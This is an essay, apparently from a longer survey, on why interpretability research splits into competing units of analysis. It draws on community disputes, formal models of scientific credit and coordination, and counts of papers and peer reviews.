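When the mechanistic community began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that they had seen much of its work before. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a new paper on reading and controlling model representations ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

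Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a similar charge from inside the safety community in early 2023. He had often heard people there advise newcomers to start projects and not to spend much time reading the literature. As a rough measure of how narrow the community's interests were, he pointed to a 2022 survey of interpretability he co-wrote. It had 21 subsections, of which one covered circuits and only four owed a significant part of their content to the safety community.

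Casper's main example was superposition. Since at least 2012, machine-learning researchers had studied "entanglement", in which a network mixes several factors across its neurons, and a 2016 paper on word embeddings had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say that polysemantic neurons are essentially the problem studied in the literature on disentangling representations, but add that this literature tends to focus on known features in generative models. Casper thought this difference unimportant and the acknowledgement too brief. In his view, two groups were now working on the same problem under different names, and the new names had cut younger researchers off from useful methods.

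One of Casper's critics replied that renaming can be productive, because people do not see everything that follows from what they already know and a new description can be a shortcut. The same commenter argued that reinventing a method teaches skills that borrowing it does not. Another thought it normal for two groups to use different words for the same idea, and asked for an example of someone claiming a specific result that had already been published. Casper accepted that reframing sometimes helps, but saw no benefit in this case and said that the two sets of terms had confused him.

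The request for a specific case was reasonable, because general resemblances are easy to find in hindsight. One of Casper's readers suggested causal scrubbing, a method from the safety community. It tests an explanation of a network by replacing every activation the explanation treats as interchangeable and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. The reader thought it was closely related to the work on causal abstraction that Geiger, Icard and Potts had published since 2020. The developers of causal scrubbing replied that they knew that work well and considered their own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their forum post.

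In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the two approaches with a third and showed that each accepts some explanations that another would reject. Causal scrubbing was therefore more than a new name for causal abstraction, but readers had no way to tell how much the methods differed until somebody did a separate comparison. Geiger and colleagues (2025) later expressed causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods in the language of causal abstraction. The incentive explanation predicts that such translations should be rare. This one appeared in an academic journal about two years after the forum comparison.

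### Money, the label and the cause of the split

By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain bluntly that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, had given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed the field over meals. The computer scientist Sasha Rush observed that mechanistic interpretability was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD.

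This is the clearest sign of incentives in the historical record, but the rewards unexpectedly led researchers to share a label. The incentive explanation requires rewards that lead them to propose new units. The label spread so widely that it no longer identified a method. Even the mechanistic community adopted gradient-based attribution, which is related to the saliency methods that Olah had coined the label to exclude.

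Publication credit is also a poor explanation for why the two communities first separated. In its first years of work on language models, the mechanistic community mostly stayed out of academic venues, and some of its members opposed publication on principle. Forum authors can still gain readers, jobs and grants from a striking new idea, so other rewards may have mattered. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split as a historical accident, in which a group with a name and a programme suited to computer vision moved into a field whose work it had not read.

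The record is good evidence for the order of events, the motives people stated, and how little contact the groups had. It cannot isolate the effect of incentives, because the newcomers differed from NLP researchers in their training, their reasons for doing the work, their funders and where they published. Separating these factors would require a similar group that entered the field under different incentives, and there was none.

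Contact between the two communities has since grown, but unevenly. Long-standing NLP researchers now often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and Potts wrote his essay for a gathering of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. But Saphra and Wiegreffe told the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024 that mechanistic researchers rarely attended it or the ACL conferences, despite invitations. The ACL's rules on posting papers before review had deterred some of them, but the ACL had relaxed those rules earlier that year.

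### Whether the field has a paradigm

Some people in both communities think the field is too young for its disagreements to be surprising. They usually put this in the terms of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, a new field has no agreed theories or methods. Researchers then settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and use it to solve puzzles. Anomalies, which are results the paradigm cannot explain, accumulate until researchers begin to question basic assumptions. If someone finds a framework that handles the anomalies better, the field gradually moves to it.

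In 2020, Olah and colleagues described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, with no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark, and others wanted tests with human users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying networks as biologists study organisms, and making small, falsifiable claims about circuits. An essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still used the word "pre-paradigmatic" in 2024.

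Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, rejects that description in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. From there it took the ideas that networks represent things, that they spread representations over many neurons, and that representations can overlap. Its methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Collecting the inputs that most excite a neuron repeats what Hubel and Wiesel did in the visual system in 1959, and silencing part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain.

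Within this paradigm Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, it was a contribution simply to show that networks contained structure people could interpret. It ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons, which neuroscientists had known under the name "mixed selectivity" since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with a study of superposition in very small networks, and soon adopted sparse autoencoders, a version of a technique that neuroscientists had used in 1996. Sharkey thinks that by 2025 this wave had reached its own crisis. He lists these anomalies:

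- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to find them or to say where one ends.
- The theory does not explain why features lie in particular geometric arrangements.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the entries in large ones turn out to be divisible.
- A feature can split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, or fail to activate where a more specific entry has taken over part of its role.
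- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads, and the partial solutions do not fit together.
- Attempts to use dictionary features for practical tasks have had mixed results.

He suggests that parameter decomposition, which his own team develops, might resolve many of these, but says it is not yet a third wave.

Commenting on the post, Adam Shai agreed that neuroscience was the source of many of the field's ideas, but thought this was bad news. He reasoned that experiments are far easier on artificial networks than on brains, so slow progress on the networks is some evidence that the framework is wrong. He also doubted that parameter decomposition was a large change, and illustrated this by rewriting part of Sharkey's argument as a case for "Activation Decomposition", which is roughly what the field already does. Sharkey replied that a method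 designed to fix the second wave's problems would naturally resemble it.

A commenter called TsviBT raised a different objection, that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the most important questions, and asked what they should say instead. Another commenter suggested "mech interp lacks good paradigms". TsviBT still wanted a single word, because fields in this condition have enough in common that people should plan research in them differently.

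The commenter who offered the shorter phrase had already graded the leading candidates out of five. The commenter gave the idea that networks represent features as directions a two for generality, partly because "feature" has no independent definition. Superposition got a three for its evidence and a five for its usefulness to later work. A mathematical account of how the parts of a language model combine got nearly full marks, but it describes the model at too low a level to answer most questions about it.

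Much of this dispute is about words. Sharkey agrees that the field lacks good paradigms, and accepts that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. Another reader objected that his history left out explainable AI researchers outside the self-described mechanistic community, who had discussed many of the same problems. Sharkey thinks more familiarity with computational neuroscience might have saved the community some time, but not a huge amount.

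Whether anomalies drive the field from one unit to the next remains an open question. Sharkey's account of the first wave fits that pattern, because polysemantic neurons pushed researchers towards learned features. The return to neurons in 2026 fits less well, because Cammarata argued that most of the anomaly had never existed and offered no new framework to explain it.

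## Formal models of credit, novelty and coordination in science

In a formal model, a theorist can change how scientists earn credit and hold everything else fixed, which the historical record does not allow. In *Modelling Scientific Communities*, O'Connor (2023) recommends models for groups and processes that are hard to study by empirical methods alone. Nobody designed the main models for interpretability research, so applying them to that field means checking whether their assumptions hold.

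### Credit as a way to divide labour

The priority rule is the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first and giving little or nothing to anyone who makes it later. Philosophers who modelled rewards of this kind at first found them useful. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods, of which method I is the more promising. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people n who use it and levels off at a ceiling p:

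P(n) = p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

The constant k sets how much each extra worker helps. Kitcher also assumed that at most one method will work and that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

If every chemist picks the more promising method, nobody is working on method II when method I fails. Chemists who want a prize divide themselves between the methods. Kitcher assumes that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so each chemist compares P(n)/n for the two methods, and a method becomes less attractive as more chemists join it. They stop switching when about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them use method I.

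Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 0.5 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and k is 0.1. If everyone uses method I, the community has a 50 per cent chance of success and each chemist has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to method II would have a chance of about 2.9 per cent. Chemists keep switching until about 63 are left on method I, which raises the community's chance of success to 79 per cent. The best split, 53 to 47, would add less than half a percentage point.

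This result is good formal support for the view that interpretability benefits from many ontologies, but it changes if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling and achieves very little with one or two. If one chemist left method I, that chemist's chance of a prize would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, so nobody leaves. If a laboratory of ten moved together, each member's chance would rise to about 0.8 per cent. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" by laboratory directors can make science more flexible. By the same reasoning, a unit of analysis that needs expensive software is more likely to come from a large team than from a lone researcher with the same idea.

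Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, tried to explain why the rule gives no credit to scientists who come second. As Romero (2017) reconstructs the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, society gains nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, so the first discoverer deserves all the credit. Scientists would still spread across research programmes if each programme earned credit for its expected contribution. Under the priority rule, more of them join the programmes with the best prospects, because credit depends on who finishes first, and Strevens argued that this makes better use of their labour.

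Romero objects that a winner contributes everything only if the finding would replicate. Referees check how an experiment was designed but do not rerun it, so researchers get the credit whether or not the result replicates. In interpretability, re-examining units that others had proposed has clearly added something. Arora and colleagues recomputed the neuron baseline, Feucht and colleagues partly translated neurons into geometry, and both results changed what readers could conclude.

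Romero also points out that credit goes to whoever the community believes was first. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that the way news spreads changes the effects of the priority rule. Nanda's misplaced credit for activation patching is an example. When two communities do not read each other's work, the same idea can earn credit for novelty twice under two names.

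Kitcher's model of competing theories is closer to the dispute over ontologies. Two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1, and q₁ is slightly larger. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that one theory overcomes its known problems and the other does not. Otherwise it gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems once enough people work on it. Dividing is then the better choice when

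p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, and u₂ worth half of u₁, p has to exceed 20 per cent for the community to gain by dividing. If the evidence can never distinguish between two ontologies, p is close to zero and, in this model, the community gains nothing by dividing.

### Selection for output and speed

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, dropped the assumption that scientists plan for credit. They simulated 100 laboratories, each with an effort level between 1 and 100 that represents the rigour of its methods and starts at 75. More effort leads to fewer false positives (reports of effects that do not exist) but also fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and laboratories can publish a test of a new hypothesis only if the result is positive.

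A laboratory with an effort of 75 wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false hypotheses it tests, while one with an effort of 15 wrongly confirms 20 per cent. By the model's formulas, the lower-effort laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many new findings, and about 69 per cent of them are false, compared with 36 per cent for the higher-effort laboratory.

At each step an old laboratory closes and a new one copies, with small random changes, the methods of a laboratory that has collected a lot of credit. More new laboratories copy the careless ones, so effort falls to near its minimum even though nobody cheats or decides to be careless.

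Smaldino and McElreath then added replication on generous terms. Laboratories could publish every replication and earned half as much for it as for a new result, while a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, although it fell more slowly when half of all studies were replications. The careless laboratories whose errors happened to go uncaught had the highest scores, so new laboratories copied them.

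The two researchers did not test every combination of settings, but they expect the result to hold wherever negative results are harder to publish or lower effort raises output. Lower effort probably does raise output in interpretability, where a team saves time by skipping a comparison with an untrained network. But every hypothesis in the simulation is either true or false, and the laboratories never disagree about what it means. The model therefore predicts more false findings within existing ontologies. It predicts more ontologies only if one also assumes that a new unit of analysis is an easy way to get a publishable result.

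A later simulation models competition for priority directly. The simulated scientists investigate or abandon questions depending on their own results and their competitors' actions, and the modellers can vary how much being first matters (ASU News, *How evolution can change science for the better*, 2021). One of the modellers reports in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that competition for priority encourages lower-quality work. Rewarding negative results, a popular reform, can also encourage such work, presumably because a hasty study that finds nothing then earns credit too.

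Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, reached a similar conclusion for scientists who do calculate. Before publishing, a scientist chooses how confident to be, p, that the result will hold up. More confidence takes more time, so the number of studies completed per year, λ(p), falls as p rises. Referees accept accurate results with probability β and erroneous ones with probability α. If published results of these two kinds earn credit c₁ and c₂, the expected credit per year is

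C(p) = λ(p) × [βc₁p + αc₂(1 − p)]

The benefit to society has the same form, with social values in place of c₁ and c₂. Heesen assumes that credit for accurate results matches their social value, but that an erroneous result earns its author more credit than its social value. Under these assumptions, a scientist who maximises credit never aims for more confidence than is best for society, and aims for less except in special cases.

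Heesen uses the curve λ(p) = 1 − p² as an example. Suppose that referees accept every accurate result and half of the erroneous ones, and that an accurate result is worth 1 to both the scientist and society, while a published error is worth 0.5 to its author and −0.5 to society. The scientist then does best by publishing at about 48 per cent confidence, but society would do best at about 65 per cent. At the lower threshold, the scientist completes about a third more studies. If referees caught every error, both figures would be about 58 per cent, so some unreliable work would remain.

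Heesen argues that abolishing journals would not remove the incentive to hurry, because readers would still have to decide quickly what to read and cite. The argument therefore applies to blog posts as well as papers. Heesen also counts a result as accurate if nobody ever tries to reproduce it. In a field with few replications, an author can thus be confident after very little checking that a result will count as accurate, which adds to the incentive to hurry.

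Kitcher's optimism about credit is compatible with Heesen's pessimism, because credit could lead researchers to divide themselves sensibly among neurons, dictionary features and parameter components while also leading each group to check its own results too little.

### Why early agreement can mislead

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how quickly a community should settle on one approach. In his models, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates they do not know. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates that judgement using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with. In simulations published in 2010, the true success rates were 50 and 49.9 per cent.

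In Zollman's model, when everyone saw everyone else's results, a run of bad luck could lead the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Groups chose correctly more often when each member saw the results of only two neighbours, because a few people kept using the better method after others had dropped it. Strong initial beliefs gave similar protection, and in that case wide communication helped. But when scientists had both strong beliefs and few contacts, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, which lasts long enough for each method to be tested fairly and then ends.

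*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the advantage of limited contact depends on the chosen parameter values, so it would be rash to advise a real field to communicate less based on this advantage. The benefit of transient diversity is better supported because it appears in several different kinds of model.

In Zollman's model, diversity outlasts its usefulness when scientists have both limited contact and strong beliefs. The long separation between NLP and the mechanistic interpretability community resembles limited contact, and a laboratory's investment in its own tools could have the same effect as strong beliefs. Zollman's scientists could count successes on one scale, whereas interpretability researchers who use different units often have no common measure, so more communication alone may not bring them to agreement.

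### A coordination game

In Kitcher's model, researchers are worse off when others choose the same method, because they compete for one prize. But groups that share an ontology also benefit, because they can reuse each other's tools and compare results. The following game illustrates the effect with arbitrary numbers.

Suppose many research groups each choose between their own ontology and a common one. A group receives a payoff of 6 if it keeps its own and 10x if it adopts the common one, where x is the share of groups that use the common one. Adopting the common ontology is therefore better when more than 60 per cent of groups use it.

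If no group uses the common ontology, a group that adopts it alone earns almost nothing, so all groups stay separate and earn 6. If every group uses it, each earns 10 and would drop to 6 by leaving. Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point between them is 60 per cent adoption. At 55 per cent, adopters earn 5.5 and start to leave, while at 65 per cent they earn 6.5 and others join.

Partial adoption can be worse than none. When 30 per cent of groups adopt, adopters earn 3 and the average across all groups is 5.1, below the 6 each group would earn if none adopted. Smaldino and McElreath similarly argue that coordinated change in real institutions often disadvantages those who move first.

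Changes in rewards move the tipping point. Suppose a benchmark based on the common units gives their users 2 extra points. Alternatively, suppose journals require an outside group to replicate each result. This takes 2 points from a group whose tools nobody else knows, but only 2(1 − x) from adopters, because more outsiders can do the work as the common ontology spreads. Finally, suppose reviewers stop rewarding novelty, which accounts for 2 of the 6 points for separate work.

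| Change | Own ontology earns | Common ontology earns | Adoption pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10x | 60% |
| Benchmark for the common units | 6 | 10x + 2 | 40% |
| Replication requirement | 4 | 12x − 2 | 50% |
| No reward for novelty | 4 | 10x | 40% |
| All of these changes | 2 | 12x | 17% |

In every row, a group that adopts alone still earns less than it would by staying separate. Better rewards make adoption easier, but several groups still have to adopt together, as in Kitcher's example of the laboratory that switches as a unit. If they never do, a replication requirement or a lower reward for novelty also means that every group earns 4 instead of 6.

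A benchmark that accepts any ontology could have the opposite effect. If comparable scores made separate work worth 7, the tipping point would rise to 70 per cent. That might be good, since groups could compare accounts without sharing units.

Now suppose that the common ontology may be wrong, with two candidates equally likely to be right. The right one yields 10x and the wrong one 7x, because interventions on the wrong one's units still work often enough to be useful. If the field settles on the wrong one, each group earns 7. No group will return to its own ontology, which yields only 6, and a group that switches alone to the right candidate earns almost nothing. Groups gain by switching only if more than 41 per cent do so together, since 10y must exceed 7(1 − y), where y is the share that switches. A worse ontology would be easier to escape, because if it yielded only 5x, groups would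 leave one by one to earn 6 with their own.

Whether to wait depends on how long the results will matter. If the field picks a candidate at random now and never changes, each group earns 8.5 a year on average. If groups stay separate for three years while they test the candidates and then adopt the right one, each earns 6 a year at first and 10 a year afterwards. Over five years, early agreement is better, by 42.5 to 38. The totals are equal after eight years, and over fifteen years waiting is better, by 138 to 127.5. This assumes that the tests work. If no evidence can distinguish the candidates, each group earns an average of 2.5 less for every year it waits, and learns nothing about which candidate is right.

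### Predictions and omissions

These models lead to several expectations that evidence from interpretability could contradict:

1. If credit favours novelty and speed, researchers should propose new units more often than they test old ones, reviewers should prefer such papers, and many results should fail cheap checks such as a neuron baseline or an untrained network.
2. If poor checking, rather than non-identifiability, causes most disagreements, they should shrink when one team applies several methods to the same network under the same tests.
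3. If groups face a coordination problem, those that share tools should also share units. Common standards should spread slowly or fade until a large bloc adopts them, and then spread fast.
4. If careers depend mainly on output, more replication should slow the decline in quality without stopping it.

Coordination failure and non-identifiability both predict that several ontologies will last for decades, so that outcome would not show which explanation is right. Comparisons like those in the second prediction could distinguish between them.

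The game gives every group the same payoffs, which is unrealistic for a field that includes companies. A company might sell tools built on its own units, or use them on models that outsiders cannot open. If that made its own ontology worth 12, it would never adopt the common one, although smaller groups might adopt the company's. The formal models also leave out funders as independent actors. A funder could pay many groups to switch at once, which no single group can arrange. But funders may also want published papers as proof of progress, as Smaldino and McElreath note, which adds to the pressure for output.

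If researchers care about being right, the outcomes in these models could be better or worse. In Kitcher's example, such researchers all choose the more promising method, and as a community they do worse than chemists who want a prize. In Heesen's model, they would check their work for longer than if they wanted only credit. Heesen cannot rule out that such motives cancel the incentive to hurry, but thinks an exact balance would be a surprising coincidence. Smaldino and McElreath believe that many scientists, perhaps most, want to discover the truth. But in their simulation poor methods spread despite good intentions, because new laboratories copy productive methods regardless of their users' motives.

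## Counts of papers and surveys of researchers

If credit favours novelty, as the formal models assume, most published papers should offer something new and reviewers should mark down papers that don't. Several recent studies have measured one or the other by counting things such as new methods, formal definitions and reviewers' complaints. None counted ontologies, so their results bear only indirectly on why researchers divide networks into different units.

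### New methods, definitions and baselines

The largest recent count comes from *Position*, the 2026 paper whose small survey found 40 explanation methods in use. *Position* searched the abstracts of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617 from six meetings of these conferences. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. On average, 77 per cent claimed a new method as their main contribution, and 11 per cent claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally.

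| Conference | New method is the main contribution | Compares with existing methods | Formal definition | Mainly mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 75% | 74% | 7% | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 80% | 69% | 7% | 23% |
| ICML 2023 | 76% | 82% | 16% | 8% |
| ICML 2024 | 75% | 74% | 10% | 17% |
| ICLR 2024 | 75% | 70% | 14% | 20% |
| ICLR 2025 | 80% | 77% | 11% | 30% |

The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. About half the papers concerned models designed to be interpretable from the start, so a "new method" was often a new kind of model rather than a new way to divide an existing one. The team did not code papers from other parts of machine learning, where new methods may be just as common. The 77 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that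 interpretability researchers are unusually keen on novelty.

The share of papers that compare their method with existing ones looks healthy, but Barez and colleagues say that many proposed methods lack adequate baselines. Both can be right, because a paper that compares one learned dictionary with another would count as making a comparison even if it left out the simpler alternatives that Barez and colleagues have in mind, such as random activations or individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found this kind of omission in research on circuits. Neither Barez and colleagues nor *Position* reports how many papers include these simpler checks, although that share would be one of the most useful figures for judging the incentive explanation.

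Older counts suggest that testing used to be weak. *Position* quotes a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in three explainability papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. Stephen Casper, the safety researcher who criticised the renaming of entanglement, found just four papers at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in the title. In his judgement, none tested its ideas in a way that an engineer would find compelling. One compared its saliency maps with a random baseline but not with similar earlier methods, and another relied on readers to see from pictures that its results were better. Four papers judged by one person against his own standard are closer to an illustration than a measurement. In the later sample of 617, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness experimentally, but the samples and criteria differ too much to establish a trend.

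### Citations and labels

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, built a citation graph of 185,384 papers. They started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. They used conference tracks to identify the interpretability and analysis papers in the starting set, and a classifier to label the rest. The number of such papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020.

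Two members of the team also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited interpretability papers and coded their themes. Analysis was a theme in 40 per cent, evaluation was a main contribution in 32 per cent, and only 26 per cent proposed a new method. Interpretability papers can evidently be highly cited without proposing a new method. However, the track exists to attract analysis, so we would expect a lower share of new methods than at the machine-learning conferences.

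Mosbach and colleagues also noticed that many influential papers introduced new metaphors. One described a type of layer as a set of "key-value memories", and another described components that read from and write to a "residual stream". This observation is the closest thing in these studies to evidence that researchers get credit for introducing a new ontology. But the team did not count the metaphors or check whether papers without one received fewer citations.

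The graph also included labels for the reason behind each citation, taken from the citation database Semantic Scholar. Other papers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often to use their methods, and least often to compare results. This pattern would fit a field where researchers mention earlier accounts more than they test them, but it is weak evidence because comparison may be the least common reason for citing a paper in other fields too.

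Keyword counts are less informative still. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications. "Interpretable machine learning" returned 4 works for 2014 and 960 for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned only 23 for 2024. They explain that such searches miss forum posts and papers that use other labels. The number missed is large, since the sample of 617 conference papers contains more than a hundred that are mainly about mechanistic interpretability. A keyword count of ontologies would have the same problem and would also count a renamed idea twice.

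### Reviewers and novelty

Most evidence about reviewers comes from ICLR, because it publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score each paper's technical and empirical "novelty and significance". Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on each measure, using only papers on which reviewers largely agreed. ICLR had accepted 88 of the 100 papers with the highest technical scores and rejected 99 of the 100 with the lowest. For empirical scores, it had accepted 95 of the highest 100 and rejected 99 of the lowest 100.

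These numbers exaggerate the effect of novelty. They leave out the middle of the range, where most decisions are hard, and the scores combine novelty with significance. Liu and Zhai also found signs that reviewers were partly scoring general quality. One AI system's novelty ratings correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' technical scores. When Liu and Zhai gave the system a summary of earlier work that belonged to a different paper, the correlation barely changed, so the ratings could not have measured what was new. They seem to have reflected how good the title and abstract looked. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

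In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and used GPT-4o to sort the praise and criticism in each review into categories. They then used a statistical model to predict each reviewer's initial rating from those categories and the length of the comments. Criticism of "Novelty & Contribution" was the strongest predictor, with an average coefficient of 0.47, followed by criticism of the experiments at 0.32. Praise for novelty had a coefficient of only 0.18.

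If this difference reflects how reviewers decide, they penalize a lack of novelty more than they reward novelty. Authors would then have a reason to make modest work look new, for instance by renaming an old idea, and less reason to attempt something radical. Replications would do badly, because "overlap with prior work" was among the most frequent complaints in the category, and a paper that tests an old unit on a new model overlaps with prior work by design.

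The evidence for this reading is limited. The category also covers papers with no clear contribution, which reviewers would dislike under any system. The statistical model scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 when it used only the length of the comments. Kargaran and colleagues say their results do not establish causes. Reviewers also frequently complained about weak or missing baselines. These complaints should discourage careless work, although reviewers won't ask for a neuron baseline if they have never thought of it.

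Reviewers and readers value more than novelty. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025) found that clear writing and substantive replies to reviewers are also associated with acceptance. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) coded the values expressed in highly cited machine-learning papers and found that building on past work was the second most common and novelty the sixth. All these studies cover machine learning in general, and none reports separate results for interpretability.

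### The effect of growth

Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* lists 1,420 submissions to NeurIPS in 2013 and 360 acceptances. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances in the main track. Both numbers grew roughly fifteenfold, and the acceptance rate was about a quarter in both years.

Growth on this scale could increase the number of concepts even if nobody's motives changed. If one accepted paper in a hundred introduced a new concept, NeurIPS would have added about 4 concepts in 2013 and 53 in 2025. The work of relating them to each other grows faster, because 4 concepts form 6 pairs and 53 form 1,378. Someone who reads 200 papers a year could have read more than half of the accepted papers in 2013, but less than 4 per cent in 2025. More researchers would therefore reinvent ideas without knowing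 it.

A rising number of concepts is thus poor evidence of novelty pressure. The number of new concepts per paper would be better evidence, as would the share of papers that test an existing concept. The closest available figure is the share of explainability papers whose main contribution is a new method. It stayed between 75 and 80 per cent across the six conferences, but they cover too short a period to reveal much.

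Growth may also make careful work less rewarding, because reviewers have less time to notice it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers often cannot run a paper's code even when its authors share it. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied first-round ratings at ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. They estimate that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In a simulation fitted to the 2027 ratings, the conference rejected 25% of papers in the top tenth by quality and accepted 40% of papers right at the threshold.

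On those figures, two borderline papers average 0.8 acceptances, and one excellent paper averages 0.75. An author who cared only about acceptances would not double the time spent on a paper to run extra checks. Heesen's model describes this kind of trade-off. Authors also care about citations and reputation, so the comparison overstates the incentive to skip the checks.

It is also unclear how much of the loss of accuracy is due to growth in submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues found that, through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, but their ratings became less informative because more papers bunched near the acceptance threshold. Most of the further loss of accuracy in 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. In an earlier experiment, in 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning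 Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compared the result with a similar test from 2014 and found that decisions had not become less consistent, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

### Surveys and career pressure

Researchers do notice the fragmentation. Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 members of the NLP community, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. They included an optional question about what was missing from interpretability research. A quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding, and a tenth mentioned the lack of consensus on reliable methods. PhD students made up 41 per cent of the sample and only five respondents were full professors, so the survey is weak evidence of what the people who hire and award grants think.

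*Position* surveyed 34 users of explanation methods, and their answers give some support to the idea that tools and weak tests matter. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because of rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. But only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, so these habits may not be typical of the people who argue about neurons and features.

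Neel Nanda directly addressed careers, which neither survey focused on, in an early forum discussion about why academics did so little mechanistic work. He thought the work was hard to publish, partly because it didn't suit benchmarks and was often qualitative. The field also had no agreed methods, which made the quality of a paper harder to judge. He suggested that a good supervisor should probably discourage a PhD student from choosing such a topic. He added that he was fairly confused about the question and might be biased towards his own kind of work.

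Nanda links weak standards to careers, which supports part of the incentive explanation. But in his account career pressure also kept students away from mechanistic interpretability, which complicates another part because it would have reduced the number of people proposing new units. That pressure seems to have eased since. The share of explainability papers that are mainly about mechanistic interpretability rose from one year to the next at all three machine-learning conferences.

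### Testing for cause

None of these studies compares what researchers produce under different incentives. New methods would also dominate if the existing ones were inadequate, or if a young field needed variety. *Position* comes closest to such a comparison. It applied the same coding to ACL 2025, where 66 per cent of papers offered a new method as their main contribution, compared with 77 per cent at the machine-learning conferences. Perhaps a venue with its own track for analysis receives more of it, but researchers who prefer analysis may also choose to submit to ACL.

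A randomised trial would avoid that problem. A funder could recruit 170 interpretability projects and randomly assign half to ordinary terms and half to a guarantee, made before they had any results, that replications, baseline checks and translations between units would earn publication and further funding on the same terms as new methods. Two years later, coders who did not know each project's group would count its new units, tests of old units and translations. With 85 projects in each group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of new-method projects from 77 to 57 per cent.

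If the guaranteed group proposed as many new units as the other group, the incentive explanation would be much weaker. If it proposed fewer, the difference would probably underestimate the effect of incentives, because everyone in the trial would still face the same job market. Researchers would then need to check whether the guaranteed group also resolved more disagreements.

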